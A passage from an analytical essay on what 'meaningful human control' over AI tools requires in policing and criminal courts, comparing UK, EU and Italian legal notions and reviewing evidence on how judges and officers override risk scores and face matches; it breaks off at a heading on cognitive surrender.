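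A human's rubber-stamp approval therefore no longer exempts a decision from the rules on automated decisions, but Parliament loosened those rules at the same time. Previously, the police could not take a significant decision by machine alone unless the law required or authorised it. That restriction now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, and it does not apply if the person explicitly consents. For other data, the police may automate the decision if they inform the person, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, tells police forces in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) that they may now automate significant decisions in more circumstances.

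The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. In principle, a minister could use this power to rule out or accept the ten-second signature.

The most detailed account of the phrase so far is the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO says the person should review the decision while they can still change it, and should have the authority to change it. They should be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. They must do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. In another document, *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO says the critical question is whether the person has real influence over the outcome.

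The draft guidance does not formally apply to the police. The ICO explains in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it covers the general data protection rules, while law enforcement has its own part of the Act. But both sets of rules use the same phrase, so a police force would be unwise to ignore the draft. By its criteria, Brandt's arrest of Keller might well count as solely automated, even though she made it in person, because she never looked at the score behind the match.

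Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment software as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice. Police forces and courts also tend to call their tools decision support, and this label doesn't establish meaningful human involvement there either.

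A careful officer can pass the British test and still lack meaningful control. In one version of the case, the tool ignores image quality and the vendor has hidden the test results. An officer with the best training available reads the high score, opens the file, finds no alibi and decides to arrest. Her involvement is real, but the tool would have scored somebody else just as highly from the same blurred picture. The arrest does not track the facts, and nothing she could reasonably have done would have changed that.

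For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can also be under meaningful human control without a human in the loop, because good design and planning can sometimes be enough. The ICO does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. It does allow for simple rules that a human has set in advance. If a shop decides which payment cards it accepts and a machine rejects the rest, the shop has made the decision. But if the machine evaluates people, the ICO wants a human to consider each of them.

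### Looking again afterwards

A right to human review lets a person ask somebody to reconsider an automated decision. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO calls this "human intervention" and distinguishes it from human involvement, which takes place before the decision. The reviewer needs access to the data the system used and any new evidence the person supplies, as well as the power to change the result. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

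Suppose the force had let its software order Keller's arrest, and he had spent Friday night in a cell. He asked for a review, and on Saturday morning a sergeant read the whole file, telephoned the bakery and released him with an apology. The sergeant's decision was under meaningful human control, but the arrest was not.

The right also depends on the person knowing about the decision, and the police often have good reason not to disclose it. British law lets them withhold the usual safeguards where necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is a sensible substitute in a covert inquiry, but the officers reconsider without hearing from the suspect, who may be the only person who knows where he was at the time of the crime.

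Explainability means that people can find out why a system produced a particular output. Where Article 22 applies, the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its draft, the ICO tells organisations to explain which factors contributed to a decision and recommends systems that record the key steps.

A tool can be fully explainable and still leave nobody in control. Suppose a bail tool shows that it adds two points for being under 23, three for a missed hearing and one for having no job, and recommends custody at five points. The magistrate can explain every score, but she detains everyone who reaches five. The tool has no field for why someone missed a hearing, so she detains even a defendant who missed his because he was in hospital. The explanation is still useful because it shows his lawyer what the tool left out, but it helps him only if the magistrate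 is willing to act on the missing fact.

### Reviewing airline passengers

EU law comes closest to the tracking condition in its rules on airline passenger data. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data, known as passenger name records, to a special unit in each country. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to pick out passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading.

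On that reading, a member of the unit must individually review every match "by non-automated means" before passing it to the police. The reviewer looks for false positives, which the CJEU described as fairly numerous, and for discriminatory results. If the reviewer finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit does not pass the match to the police. The authorities must take the human review into account and, where applicable, prefer its result to the machine's.

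The CJEU also held that each state must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, so that the outcome does not depend on who is on duty, and that the unit must document its reviews. The software's criteria must cover exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. In Keller's case, a similar rule would have required the force to look for facts such as his night shift, rather than merely have an officer available who could have looked.

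The CJEU also held that the directive's reference to "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weights they give them, without human intervention or review. It might be impossible to understand why such a system had picked someone out. The individual review could then become pointless, and the passenger might lose any effective way to challenge the result in court. The ruling does not ban all machine learning, because a model that people have tested and then frozen does not change its own criteria, although it may be just as hard to understand.

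Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to bring a challenge in court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine them, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

The CJEU also addressed who does the checking. When the police later ask the unit for a passenger's data, a court or an independent body with no involvement in the investigation must normally approve the request first, so Brandt's sergeant would not qualify. The tracing condition is still only partly met, though, because these duties fall on states, units and authorities. A unit could keep perfect records even if no one person both understood the software and knew they would have to answer for a wrongful match.

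### Oversight by design

Human oversight, in the AI Act, is a legal duty to design and use a system so that people can monitor, interpret and override it. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems. For policing, the Act's list covers tools that:

- estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- serve as polygraphs or similar devices;
- evaluate the reliability of evidence;
- assess the likelihood that someone will offend or reoffend, if they do not rely solely on profiling;
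- profile people in the course of an investigation or prosecution.

Biometric systems have their own entry, and so do tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case.

The list of high-risk systems has gaps. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* notes that the European Commission's original proposal also included crime analytics, which is software that searches large sets of data for investigators. The final Act leaves it out, even though a chart of connections between suspects that such software produces may enter the prosecution's file and reach the court. The Act also exempts listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

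Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available information that should raise doubt. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Two people must check a biometric identification match, with exceptions for law enforcement.

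This is a good description of what an overseer needs, and Brandt had almost all of it. Her tool displayed a low score, she had taken the training course and she was free to discard the match. Article 14 is mainly about enabling people to intervene, so a compliant system can lead to an arrest even if the officer never uses any of these abilities. The article also does not mention time, so an order from the force to act within ten minutes would not make the manufacturer's design any less compliant.

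Article 14 can also be read more generously. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to fundamental rights. Another article obliges the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent people with training, authority and the necessary support. A court could decide that support includes enough time to read the file, which would bring oversight much closer to meaningful control, though it would still not require anyone to answer for the arrest.

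One of the AI Act's prohibitions comes closer to the tracking condition. It bans tools that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The police may still use such a tool to support a human assessment if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The law thus requires more than the presence of a human, because it also prescribes what that human must rely on.

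The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses in policing and justice. Until then, a European police force that buys a new system must rely mainly on Article 11 and national law for rules on the human role in its decisions.

### Under user control

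The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a principle for the courts with a name much like meaningful human control. Its 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems requires that AI remain "under user control". This means that a system should not dictate to its users, who should know what they are dealing with and make their own choices. The principle mainly protects the judge's freedom to decide. Italian law now secures that freedom by reserving judicial decisions to the judge.

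The Council's commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, turned the charter into a questionnaire for the officials who buy or develop court software. The section on user control in the *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025) has five main questions. Four cover whether users know they are dealing with AI and have documentation and training. The other is whether the system is likely to give wrong or misleading results. An official who answers yes has to say what the court will do about it, and the suggested measures are advice to users and explanations of the results. For several other failings, the questionnaire tells the official to reconsider using the system at all.

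The risks CEPEJ lists include systems that judges cannot easily opt out of and unexplainable AI that limits a judge's accountability. But a judge can have all the choice and information that the principle calls for and still lack meaningful control. Suppose she has taken the training and freely chooses a program to summarise a long file. The summary leaves out the page on which the main witness withdrew his statement, and she convicts. She controlled her own choices, but the verdict would have been the same whether or not the witness had withdrawn his statement.

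The table compares what each notion requires by its own terms. A court or police force may of course do more.

| Notion | Power to override | Understanding | Time | Responsiveness to reasons | Answerable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Only the power to withhold the required act | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on solely automated decisions (Article 11) | Unclear, because the text does not define the human's part | No | No | No | No |
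| Meaningful human involvement (ICO draft) | Yes | Yes | Before the decision takes effect, with no minimum | Partly: the person should consider the relevant data and factors | No, but the organisation should keep a record |
| Right to human review (ICO draft) | Yes, after the decision | Yes, for the reviewer | No minimum for the review itself | Only at the review | No |
| Explainability | No | Yes, of how the output came about | No | No | No |
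| Review of passenger matches (*Ligue des droits humains*) | Yes | Yes | Before the match reaches the police, with no minimum | Largely: a match without grounds for suspicion goes no further | Only units and authorities |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Partly: oversight must aim to reduce risks to rights | No |
| "Under user control" | Yes, as freedom of choice | Yes | No | No | No |
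| Meaningful human control | Not always at the moment of use, if design and planning do the work | Yes, by at least one person | Enough for the relevant reasons to affect the outcome | Yes | Yes |

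## What the concept requires of a criminal court

A judge who understands the difference between oversight and control must still decide what to require when a prosecutor offers a face match. The two most complete answers come from Italy. In 2020, Ubertis set out five conditions that a court should impose before relying on a tool's result, and restated them in 2024. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted levels of control from the weapons debate and proposed rules for choosing the right level for each judicial task.

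### Five conditions for relying on a result

The five conditions exist partly because nobody can say exactly what state a self-learning system was in when it produced a result, so the calculation can't be checked completely. But Ubertis would want the conditions for simpler tools too, because his main worry is the fairness of the trial. If the prosecution brings a result that the defence and the judge cannot question, the parties no longer argue on equal terms. He also denies that the machine is neutral. Somebody chose which records to store, how many were enough, how to turn events into data and how much weight to give each factor, and those choices affect every result.

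He would require that:

1. the way the tool works is public and open to peer review;
2. the tool has a known potential error rate;
3. explanations turn the technical formula into the legal rule beneath it, so that the judge, the parties and their lawyers can understand it;
4. the parties can argue about the stored data, the groups into which the tool sorts them and the correlations it draws, especially where these bear on the case;
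5. the judge justifies accepting the result in the light of what emerged at trial.

To see what each condition is for, suppose that Keller had no alibi and is now on trial. The evidence against him is the face match and the testimony of a neighbour who saw a tall man running from the petrol station.

Ubertis took peer review and error rates from *Daubert*, a 1993 case in which the US Supreme Court told judges how to recognise sound expert evidence. Peer review helps meet the tracking condition, because outsiders may discover that a tool responds to the wrong thing, as the wolf classifier responded to snow. It also helps a little with tracing, because a vendor can hardly claim not to know about a published flaw.

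Publishing the code is not enough, however. *When it is (also) algorithms and AI that decide on criminal matters* (Lasagni and Contissa, 2020) describes a French university enrolment system whose source code the authorities released in 2016. Experts still could not reconstruct the system's decisions, because they also depended on data from outside databases. The problem is worse with machine learning, because the code shows how the system learned but not the resulting model.

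The error rate also serves tracking, because it indicates how often a search points to an innocent person. But a single figure can mislead because it combines two kinds of error. Suppose two bail tools each misjudge 100 defendants in 1,000. One wrongly labels 80 safe people dangerous and 20 dangerous people safe, while the other does the reverse. Their error rates are identical, but a defendant would much rather face the second tool. Designers do make such trade-offs between the two errors. Lasagni and Contissa report that HART, a tool developed by police in Durham and the University of Cambridge, was more likely to rate a low-risk person as high-risk than to make the opposite mistake. The error rate must also be measured under conditions comparable to those in the case. An error rate for passport photographs would be of very little use to Keller's judge in assessing a blurred still taken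 at night.

The idea of turning a formula into a legal rule comes from Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that the court let public bodies automate standard procedures only if citizens and judges could understand the reasons for the results. Put into words, the bail tool that recommends custody at five points has this rule: "detain anyone under 23 who has missed a hearing". Hardly any legislature would enact that, and a defence lawyer who hears it will know what to challenge. The translation serves both conditions by showing which reasons the tool responds to and giving the judge some of the understanding that tracing requires.

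Translation works less well for a face match, because a similarity score isn't based on a legal rule. The best translation would be something like "this is the closest face in our collection", which would at least keep a judge from misreading "match" as Brandt did.

Ubertis's condition about arguing over the data gives the defence its chance to contest a tool's output. COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending, is an example of a tool used without that condition. According to Lasagni and Contissa, it draws on a questionnaire of 137 questions and compares the person with data about groups, but its owner does not disclose how the answers affect the score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to use a COMPAS score, although nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population. Under Ubertis's conditions, the defence could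 have asked which people the tool had compared Loomis with and why. Such arguments support tracking because the parties often know facts that are missing from the data.

However, the data may be hard to get. Private companies often hold them, sometimes in another country, as Giulia Lasagni points out in a chapter of *Intelligenza artificiale e processo penale* (Di Paolo and Pressacco, eds., 2022). The data also concern people who are not involved in the case and have a claim to privacy.

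The last condition, that the judge justify accepting the result, contributes most to tracing because it makes a named person answer for the use of the output. Ubertis ties it to the reasoned evaluation of evidence, which rules out a conviction based on an intuition the judge cannot explain. He accepts a tool's output only as a hypothesis, not as a binding prediction, so it always needs support from other evidence. The duty also helps with tracking, because a judge who has to write down how the match fits with the neighbour's testimony will probably notice if Keller is too short to be the person the neighbour described.

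A jury gives no reasons, so it cannot satisfy this last condition. Lasagni and Contissa call juries "human black boxes". In a jury trial, meaningful human control therefore depends entirely on the other four conditions.

Even in a trial before professional judges, the conditions leave a gap in tracing. None of them obliges the people who built or bought the tool to answer for it. The judge answers for the verdict, but tracing also requires her to understand what the tool can do, and she may not have heard of it before the trial. The conditions therefore work only if she can learn enough during the trial. Ubertis thinks she can, with help from experts. He applies the conditions only to trials because he considers it unreasonable to impose them on investigators.

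### Three roles and a set of rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini start with the person rather than the tool. From their three purposes of human control, they derive three roles for that person: fail-safe, focus of accountability (which for a judge includes civil or disciplinary liability) and moral agent.

The fail-safe role corresponds to tracking and the accountability role to tracing. The moral-agent role has no equivalent in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition. They accept that good design can sometimes keep a system under control with nobody supervising it. A sentencing program might meet both of their conditions if it responded to every relevant reason and had a designer who understood it and would answer for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object, because they think people may have a right to be judged by other people.

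The roles also create supporting duties, such as training users and designing tools that can explain their results. How demanding these duties are depends on the task. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare two surgical robots with the same formal level of autonomy. ROBODOC mills bone, which is rigid and predictable. STAR, an experimental robot, stitches soft tissue, which moves as the patient breathes, so a surgeon has to watch it more closely. When a more advanced robot proposes a plan for an operation, the surgeon must also understand the reasons for it, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time. A judge who receives a recommendation needs to be able to do the same.

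Amoroso and Tamburrini number their four levels for the courts L0 (support), L1 (a recommendation), L2 (a binding decision that a human checks on request) and L3 (a final decision). They propose "if-then" rules that set the level according to what the task is, where in the law it arises and how the program works.

They do not write the rules out in full, but they say what should guide them:

- Techniques that make a program less predictable, such as deep learning, push strongly towards L0.
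- Routine work is the best candidate for L1 or L2.
- Decisions about family relationships and other fundamental rights need L0 or L1, just like those about personal freedom.
- L3 is acceptable only for rights that people can give up, and only with the informed consent of everyone concerned.

L2 would be enough for a claim over an unpaid 300-euro invoice, because the task is a formal check, the field is small claims and the program can follow fixed rules. A judge would need to look at the case only if the debtor objected.

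Keller's bail decision is harder. The program's task is to recommend custody or release, and because his freedom is at stake, the court must use L0 or L1. If the program adds up points by a fixed rule, the court may use either level. If it uses deep learning, the court should use L0, where the program may support the magistrate but not recommend a decision.

It is unclear what that would change. The SCHUFA case suggests that a score magistrates nearly always follow is more than support, even if the rules call it support. At L0, unlike at L1, magistrates don't have to explain a departure from the score. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that L0 is unproblematic only if the machine has not biased the person's deliberation. If so, anyone determining the level has to look at how magistrates use the tool as well as at the tool itself.

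Even ordinary drafting help can cause problems at L0. Ubertis would let a judge have a program draft a decision for her own use, but if others learned the draft's contents before she ruled, they could reasonably suspect her of having prejudged the case.

Suppose the prosecutor wants to introduce the face match at trial. A program checks that the vendor has a certificate and that the still has enough pixels, and it recommends admitting the match. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the admissibility of evidence as their example of routine work, which points to L1 or L2. But the case is criminal and could end in prison, which points to L0 or L1. L1 is probably the right level because it fits both considerations. However, Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say which consideration should take priority when the two conflict. A court that regarded admissibility as mere procedure could choose L2 and let the program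 admit the match unless Keller's lawyer objected.

### Is admissibility routine?

Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote for the volume *New Pathways to Civil Justice in Europe*, which may explain their choice of example. In a civil dispute over money, a judge who admits a doubtful document can often give it little weight later, but a jury may be unable to discount a face match in the same way.

The ruling also matters before professional judges. Ubertis argues that it would make no sense for a judge to admit evidence if she could not later give reasonable criteria for evaluating it. Deciding at this stage whether the evidence convinces her would prejudge the case, so she should ask instead whether it can produce a result that the parties and the public can check. By that test he would exclude dowsing, spiritualism, and graphology that claims to read character from handwriting. A face search passes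 more easily, but whether a particular search passes depends on the image, the collection searched, and what the vendor will disclose.

A 2019 Italian case shows how important a ruling on evidence can be. A defendant wanted to use SARI, the Italian police's face-recognition system, as evidence in his favour. The Court of Cassation rejected his appeal because his lawyer had not documented the system's scientific validity. Lasagni suspects a double standard, since the police use SARI all the time. The court may have been right to ask for proof, but if a program had processed the request as a formality, its ruling would not have addressed why only the defence had to supply that proof.

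Scholars of criminal evidence also treat the subject as more than routine. *L'intelligenza artificiale nel processo penale* (Raucci, 2025) is devoted entirely to how courts admit and take evidence from AI.

Still, some questions of admissibility are simple. Ubertis gives the example of a party who wants an expert to check whether a telephone recording is genuine, so that a witness can identify the voice on it. If everyone knows that the witness has been completely deaf from birth, the expert's work would be useless. Checking whether a party filed its witness list on time is even simpler. The rules therefore need only a small change. Amoroso and Tamburrini already distinguish "formal verifications" from other tasks, and a program could do those at L1 or L2. In a criminal case, a ruling on whether a method is sound enough to use against the defendant belongs at L0.

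### Can a judge review what she cannot reconstruct?

Both schemes depend on a judge being able to do something useful with the right information, which Lasagni and Contissa doubt. They start from the right to an effective remedy, guaranteed by the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In criminal matters, this right requires an authority that can re-examine the facts as well as the law. EU law provides for at least human intervention in automated decisions, but they think the person who intervenes will seldom be able to re-examine anything.

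Lasagni and Contissa's main comparison is with medicine. A doctor who receives a machine's diagnosis can catch an obvious mistake. Otherwise, she has little choice but to trust the system or ignore it, especially when she is short of time. People often build such systems to find patterns that humans cannot see, so she has nothing of her own to compare the result with. They expect judges to end up in the same position.

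They conceded in 2020 that criminal courts usually have more time than hospitals. But Lasagni warned in 2022 that an overloaded judge might need longer to check the machine properly than to decide the case from scratch, and so would be tempted to trust or distrust it without checking. She also noted that judges already struggle with ordinary digital evidence. She concluded that human review mostly gives the law somebody to hold responsible, which comes close to making the judge a scapegoat.

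Ubertis replies to this objection that the judge does not work alone. In the trial he has in mind, the court appoints an expert, the parties bring their own, and all of them answer questions. They examine the tool from different points of view, so together they can establish how it works, how often it errs and what rule it applies. The judge can then use their arguments in the reasons for her decision.

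He thinks the judge needs only a "culture of criteria", a phrase he borrows to mean enough understanding to tell whether the experts used valid methods and applied them correctly. Even a judge who knows the science should, in his view, appoint an expert, because the parties cannot cross-examine the judge.

He also finds the objection ambiguous, because "automated decision" sometimes means the machine's output and sometimes the judge's ruling that adopts it. If it means the ruling, human control would come only on appeal, whereas Ubertis wants the parties to examine the tool before the judge rules.

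The disagreement has narrowed over time. In 2020, Lasagni and Contissa refused to treat AI assessments as ordinary expert evidence, because judges lack the skills to understand them fully. They proposed instead that if the trial court had relied on one AI tool, the defendant could have a different one repeat the assessment on appeal. Each judicial district would keep a register of certified tools for this purpose. The idea comes from aviation, where engineers have different systems perform the same function so that one can reveal another's faults. By 2022, Lasagni was suggesting that the judge weigh the two results much as she weighs competing expert opinions. Ubertis also supports comparing tools. He would have the experts run several at once, put more trust in the results if they agree, and perhaps use none of them if they disagree.

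Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each tool gives a wrong yes-or-no answer in one case out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree in 82 cases out of 100 and be wrong in only one of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree in all 100 cases and be wrong in ten. Two risk tools trained on the same arrest records may well be closer to the second situation. Lasagni and Contissa ask for different manufacturers, programming teams and components, but they should also have asked for different training data.

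Ubertis's reply deals well with the judge's ignorance, since experts can explain a good deal to her. It helps less with the machine's opacity, because even experts cannot reconstruct the calculation. But they may not need to. Lasagni and Contissa themselves mention counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. If a judge learns that a bail tool recommends custody for a defendant aged 22 but would recommend release if he were 23, she knows something important about the tool without looking inside it. Applying the tracking condition involves very nearly the same question of which changes to the inputs would change the result.

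The reply is much weaker where there are no experts. A bail hearing may last a few minutes, and a defendant who pleads guilty may never get a hearing on the evidence. Lasagni and Contissa point out that risk tools mostly deal with street crime, whose defendants are often poor, and a public register of tools would help people who cannot pay for an expert. They would rely more on certification in minor cases, such as offences that carry only a fine. Ubertis has the stronger argument for contested trials with competent experts on both sides, but the objection still applies to the other proceedings in which courts make most of their decisions.

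### Reasons for disagreeing and reasons for agreeing

That leaves the one-sided duty at L1, where a judge owes reasons for departing from the program's recommendation but not for following it.

The rule has some merit. A judge who overrides a sound recommendation on a hunch may treat two similar defendants differently, and written reasons help a higher court notice this. Human predictions are also open to doubt. Lasagni and Contissa observe that judges who assess risk often rely on "intuition" or "experience", which are no easier to check than an algorithm.

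But a magistrate may have forty bail cases to decide in a day. She can agree with the program without giving reasons. If she disagrees, she must spend a quarter of an hour writing them, and if the man she releases robs somebody, they will be in the newspapers. She will probably disagree only when she is very sure. The rule also makes automatic agreement harder to detect, because the files will contain reasons only for the cases in which she departed from the program. Amoroso and Tamburrini want to prevent automation bias, but this part of their scheme seems likely to encourage it. That is a prediction from incentives, and they offer no data on how judges behave under such a rule.

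They might answer that the L1 rule would merely add to the general duty courts already have to give reasons, which the Italian constitution imposes on all judicial decisions. But that duty achieves very little if "the program recommended it" counts as a reason. Ubertis's fifth condition rules out that reason, because it requires the judge to justify accepting the recommendation by what emerged at trial.

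Yet Ubertis also suggests that a judge who rejects the machine's answer might owe "reinforced" reasons, stronger than the usual ones. He wants to avoid a return to legal proof, the old system in which the law fixed in advance how much each kind of evidence was worth, and he thinks it helps that the machine's answer counts only if the judge accepts it. Requiring stronger reasons only from judges who disagree works against that aim, because it gives the machine's answer a weight that no witness's testimony has.

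In criminal cases, requiring a judge to explain why she departs from the program's recommendation protects the defendant if the program recommends release and she orders custody. But the requirement works against him if the program recommends custody and she wants to release him. The presumption of innocence suggests instead that a judge who takes away someone's freedom should give full reasons whatever the program recommended, and that at least one of them should be a fact about the defendant that she has checked herself.

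## Whether people who review AI outputs really control them

Ubertis, like Amoroso and Tamburrini, assumes that the person who receives an AI output can tell a good one from a bad one. Researchers have tested this assumption in courts and laboratories, with mixed results. A fair number of rejected outputs does not by itself prove that the reviewers are in charge, although a police force or court might prefer to count rejections because that is easier than testing the reviewers' judgment.

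### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether two photographs show the same man, and is right 80% of the time. A reviewer who overrides 30% of its answers at random lowers accuracy to 62%, even though she looks independent. Out of 100 answers, she leaves 56 right ones alone and happens to correct 6 wrong ones. A second reviewer overrides 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. She overrides only 20 answers out of 100, but raises accuracy to 84%.

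Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *a* the share of right outputs the reviewer overrides and *b* the share of wrong outputs she overrides. Each override turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so:

final accuracy = *p* − *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Review improves accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are correct. If the tool is right with probability *p*, and she overrides right outputs with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, then (1 − *p*)*b* must be greater than *pa*, which means that *b*/*a* must be greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With a tool that is right 80% of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, she must be more than nineteen times as likely.

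| Tool is right | Right outputs overridden | Wrong outputs overridden | All outputs overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 62% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 68% |
| 80% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 84% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 14% | 78% |
| 95% | 10% | 60% | 12.5% | 88.5% |

The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, but their results differ by 16 percentage points. The fourth is three times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Her decisions therefore respond to the facts, as the tracking condition requires, but she still makes the results slightly worse. The last row counts against the hope that better tools will make review easier, because the reviewer who improved the weaker tool's results makes the stronger tool's results worse.

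The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If a magistrate thinks jailing a harmless defendant is twice as bad as releasing a dangerous one, overriding recommendations of custody is worthwhile as long as more than a third of her overrides are right. The law, rather than the vendor, should set that ratio.

To find *a* and *b*, somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. This is hard in bail cases because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

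### Risk scores in real courts

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided part of that problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. At the first hearing, the judge either released the person on a signature, with no deposit, or required cash bail. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge also received a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and roughly eight facts about criminal history.

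Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well if released without cash bail. If the judge releases more of these people when the score is available, that many fewer people faced cash bail needlessly. The researchers can therefore measure how the score changes the error rate, even though they cannot measure the error rate itself.

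The score did not significantly change the judge's accuracy in predicting missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75% of the cases where the judge had seen it and about 70% of the cases where the judge had not, so the score increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points. An auditor who had only the 75% figure would have greatly overestimated the score's influence.

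When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. Following it every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, so the judge was right to keep the power to override it. But seeing the score did not make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that it would be best to show the judge the score only in cases with several high risk ratings. That rule would have cut the error rate for new crimes by just one percentage point.

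The trial covers one county, and a trial's design may affect how judges respond to a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's responsiveness as depending partly on that design, including which cases get the score. A judge who sees the score in every other case may treat it differently from one who sees it in every case.

Virginia courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score influenced judges, but they diverted fewer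 than half of the people recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. They found no change in the overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders and no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was that judges were lenient to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that following the tool in every case would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, whereas the actual increase was 4 points. Many of these overrides count as mistakes if reoffending is the only measure. But sentencing law has long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less blameworthy, so the judges were responding to a relevant reason that the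 score left out. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac concluded that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for the young.

The discretion that let Virginia judges take youth into account also allowed overrides that are harder to defend. Racial disparities grew among the judges who responded most to the score, partly because judges treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores.

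*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing instrument after its introduction in 2020.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that risk tools have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. It also describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seemed to pick out informative facts, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges often jailed people for having an address in another state, which predicted very little.

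Judges in real cases often depart from risk scores, but only some of them do it well, so the main worry is not that judges simply follow the scores. This evidence comes mostly from the United States and from fairly simple tools that supply a number. It may not apply to tools that supply an identification or a finished argument.

### Reviewing faces and fingerprints

A person who reviews a face match can look at the same photographs the machine compared, but most people are bad at comparing strangers' faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people lists of candidates from a system for detecting passport fraud. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate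 than either group.

Seeing the machine's answer first also biases reviewers. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were after telling some of them that a computer or a person had already judged the pair. The earlier judgment shifted the ratings whether it came from a computer or a person. The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well, but they changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match. In terms of the formula, a reviewer who has just read "match" will override fewer correct matches and fewer incorrect ones.

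Experts can also be influenced by how a system presents its results. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) inserted lists from a fingerprint search system into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied where the true match appeared. The examiners were more likely to make a false identification near the top of a list, even when the correct print was further down. This is stronger evidence than a test on volunteers because the examiners believed they were doing ordinary work.

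Reviewers can reject many of a system's matches and still accept many wrong ones. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the London police's trials of live facial recognition, in which cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist. Officers rejected 16 of the system's 42 matches, an override rate of 38%, and accepted the other 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

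### Cognitive surrender

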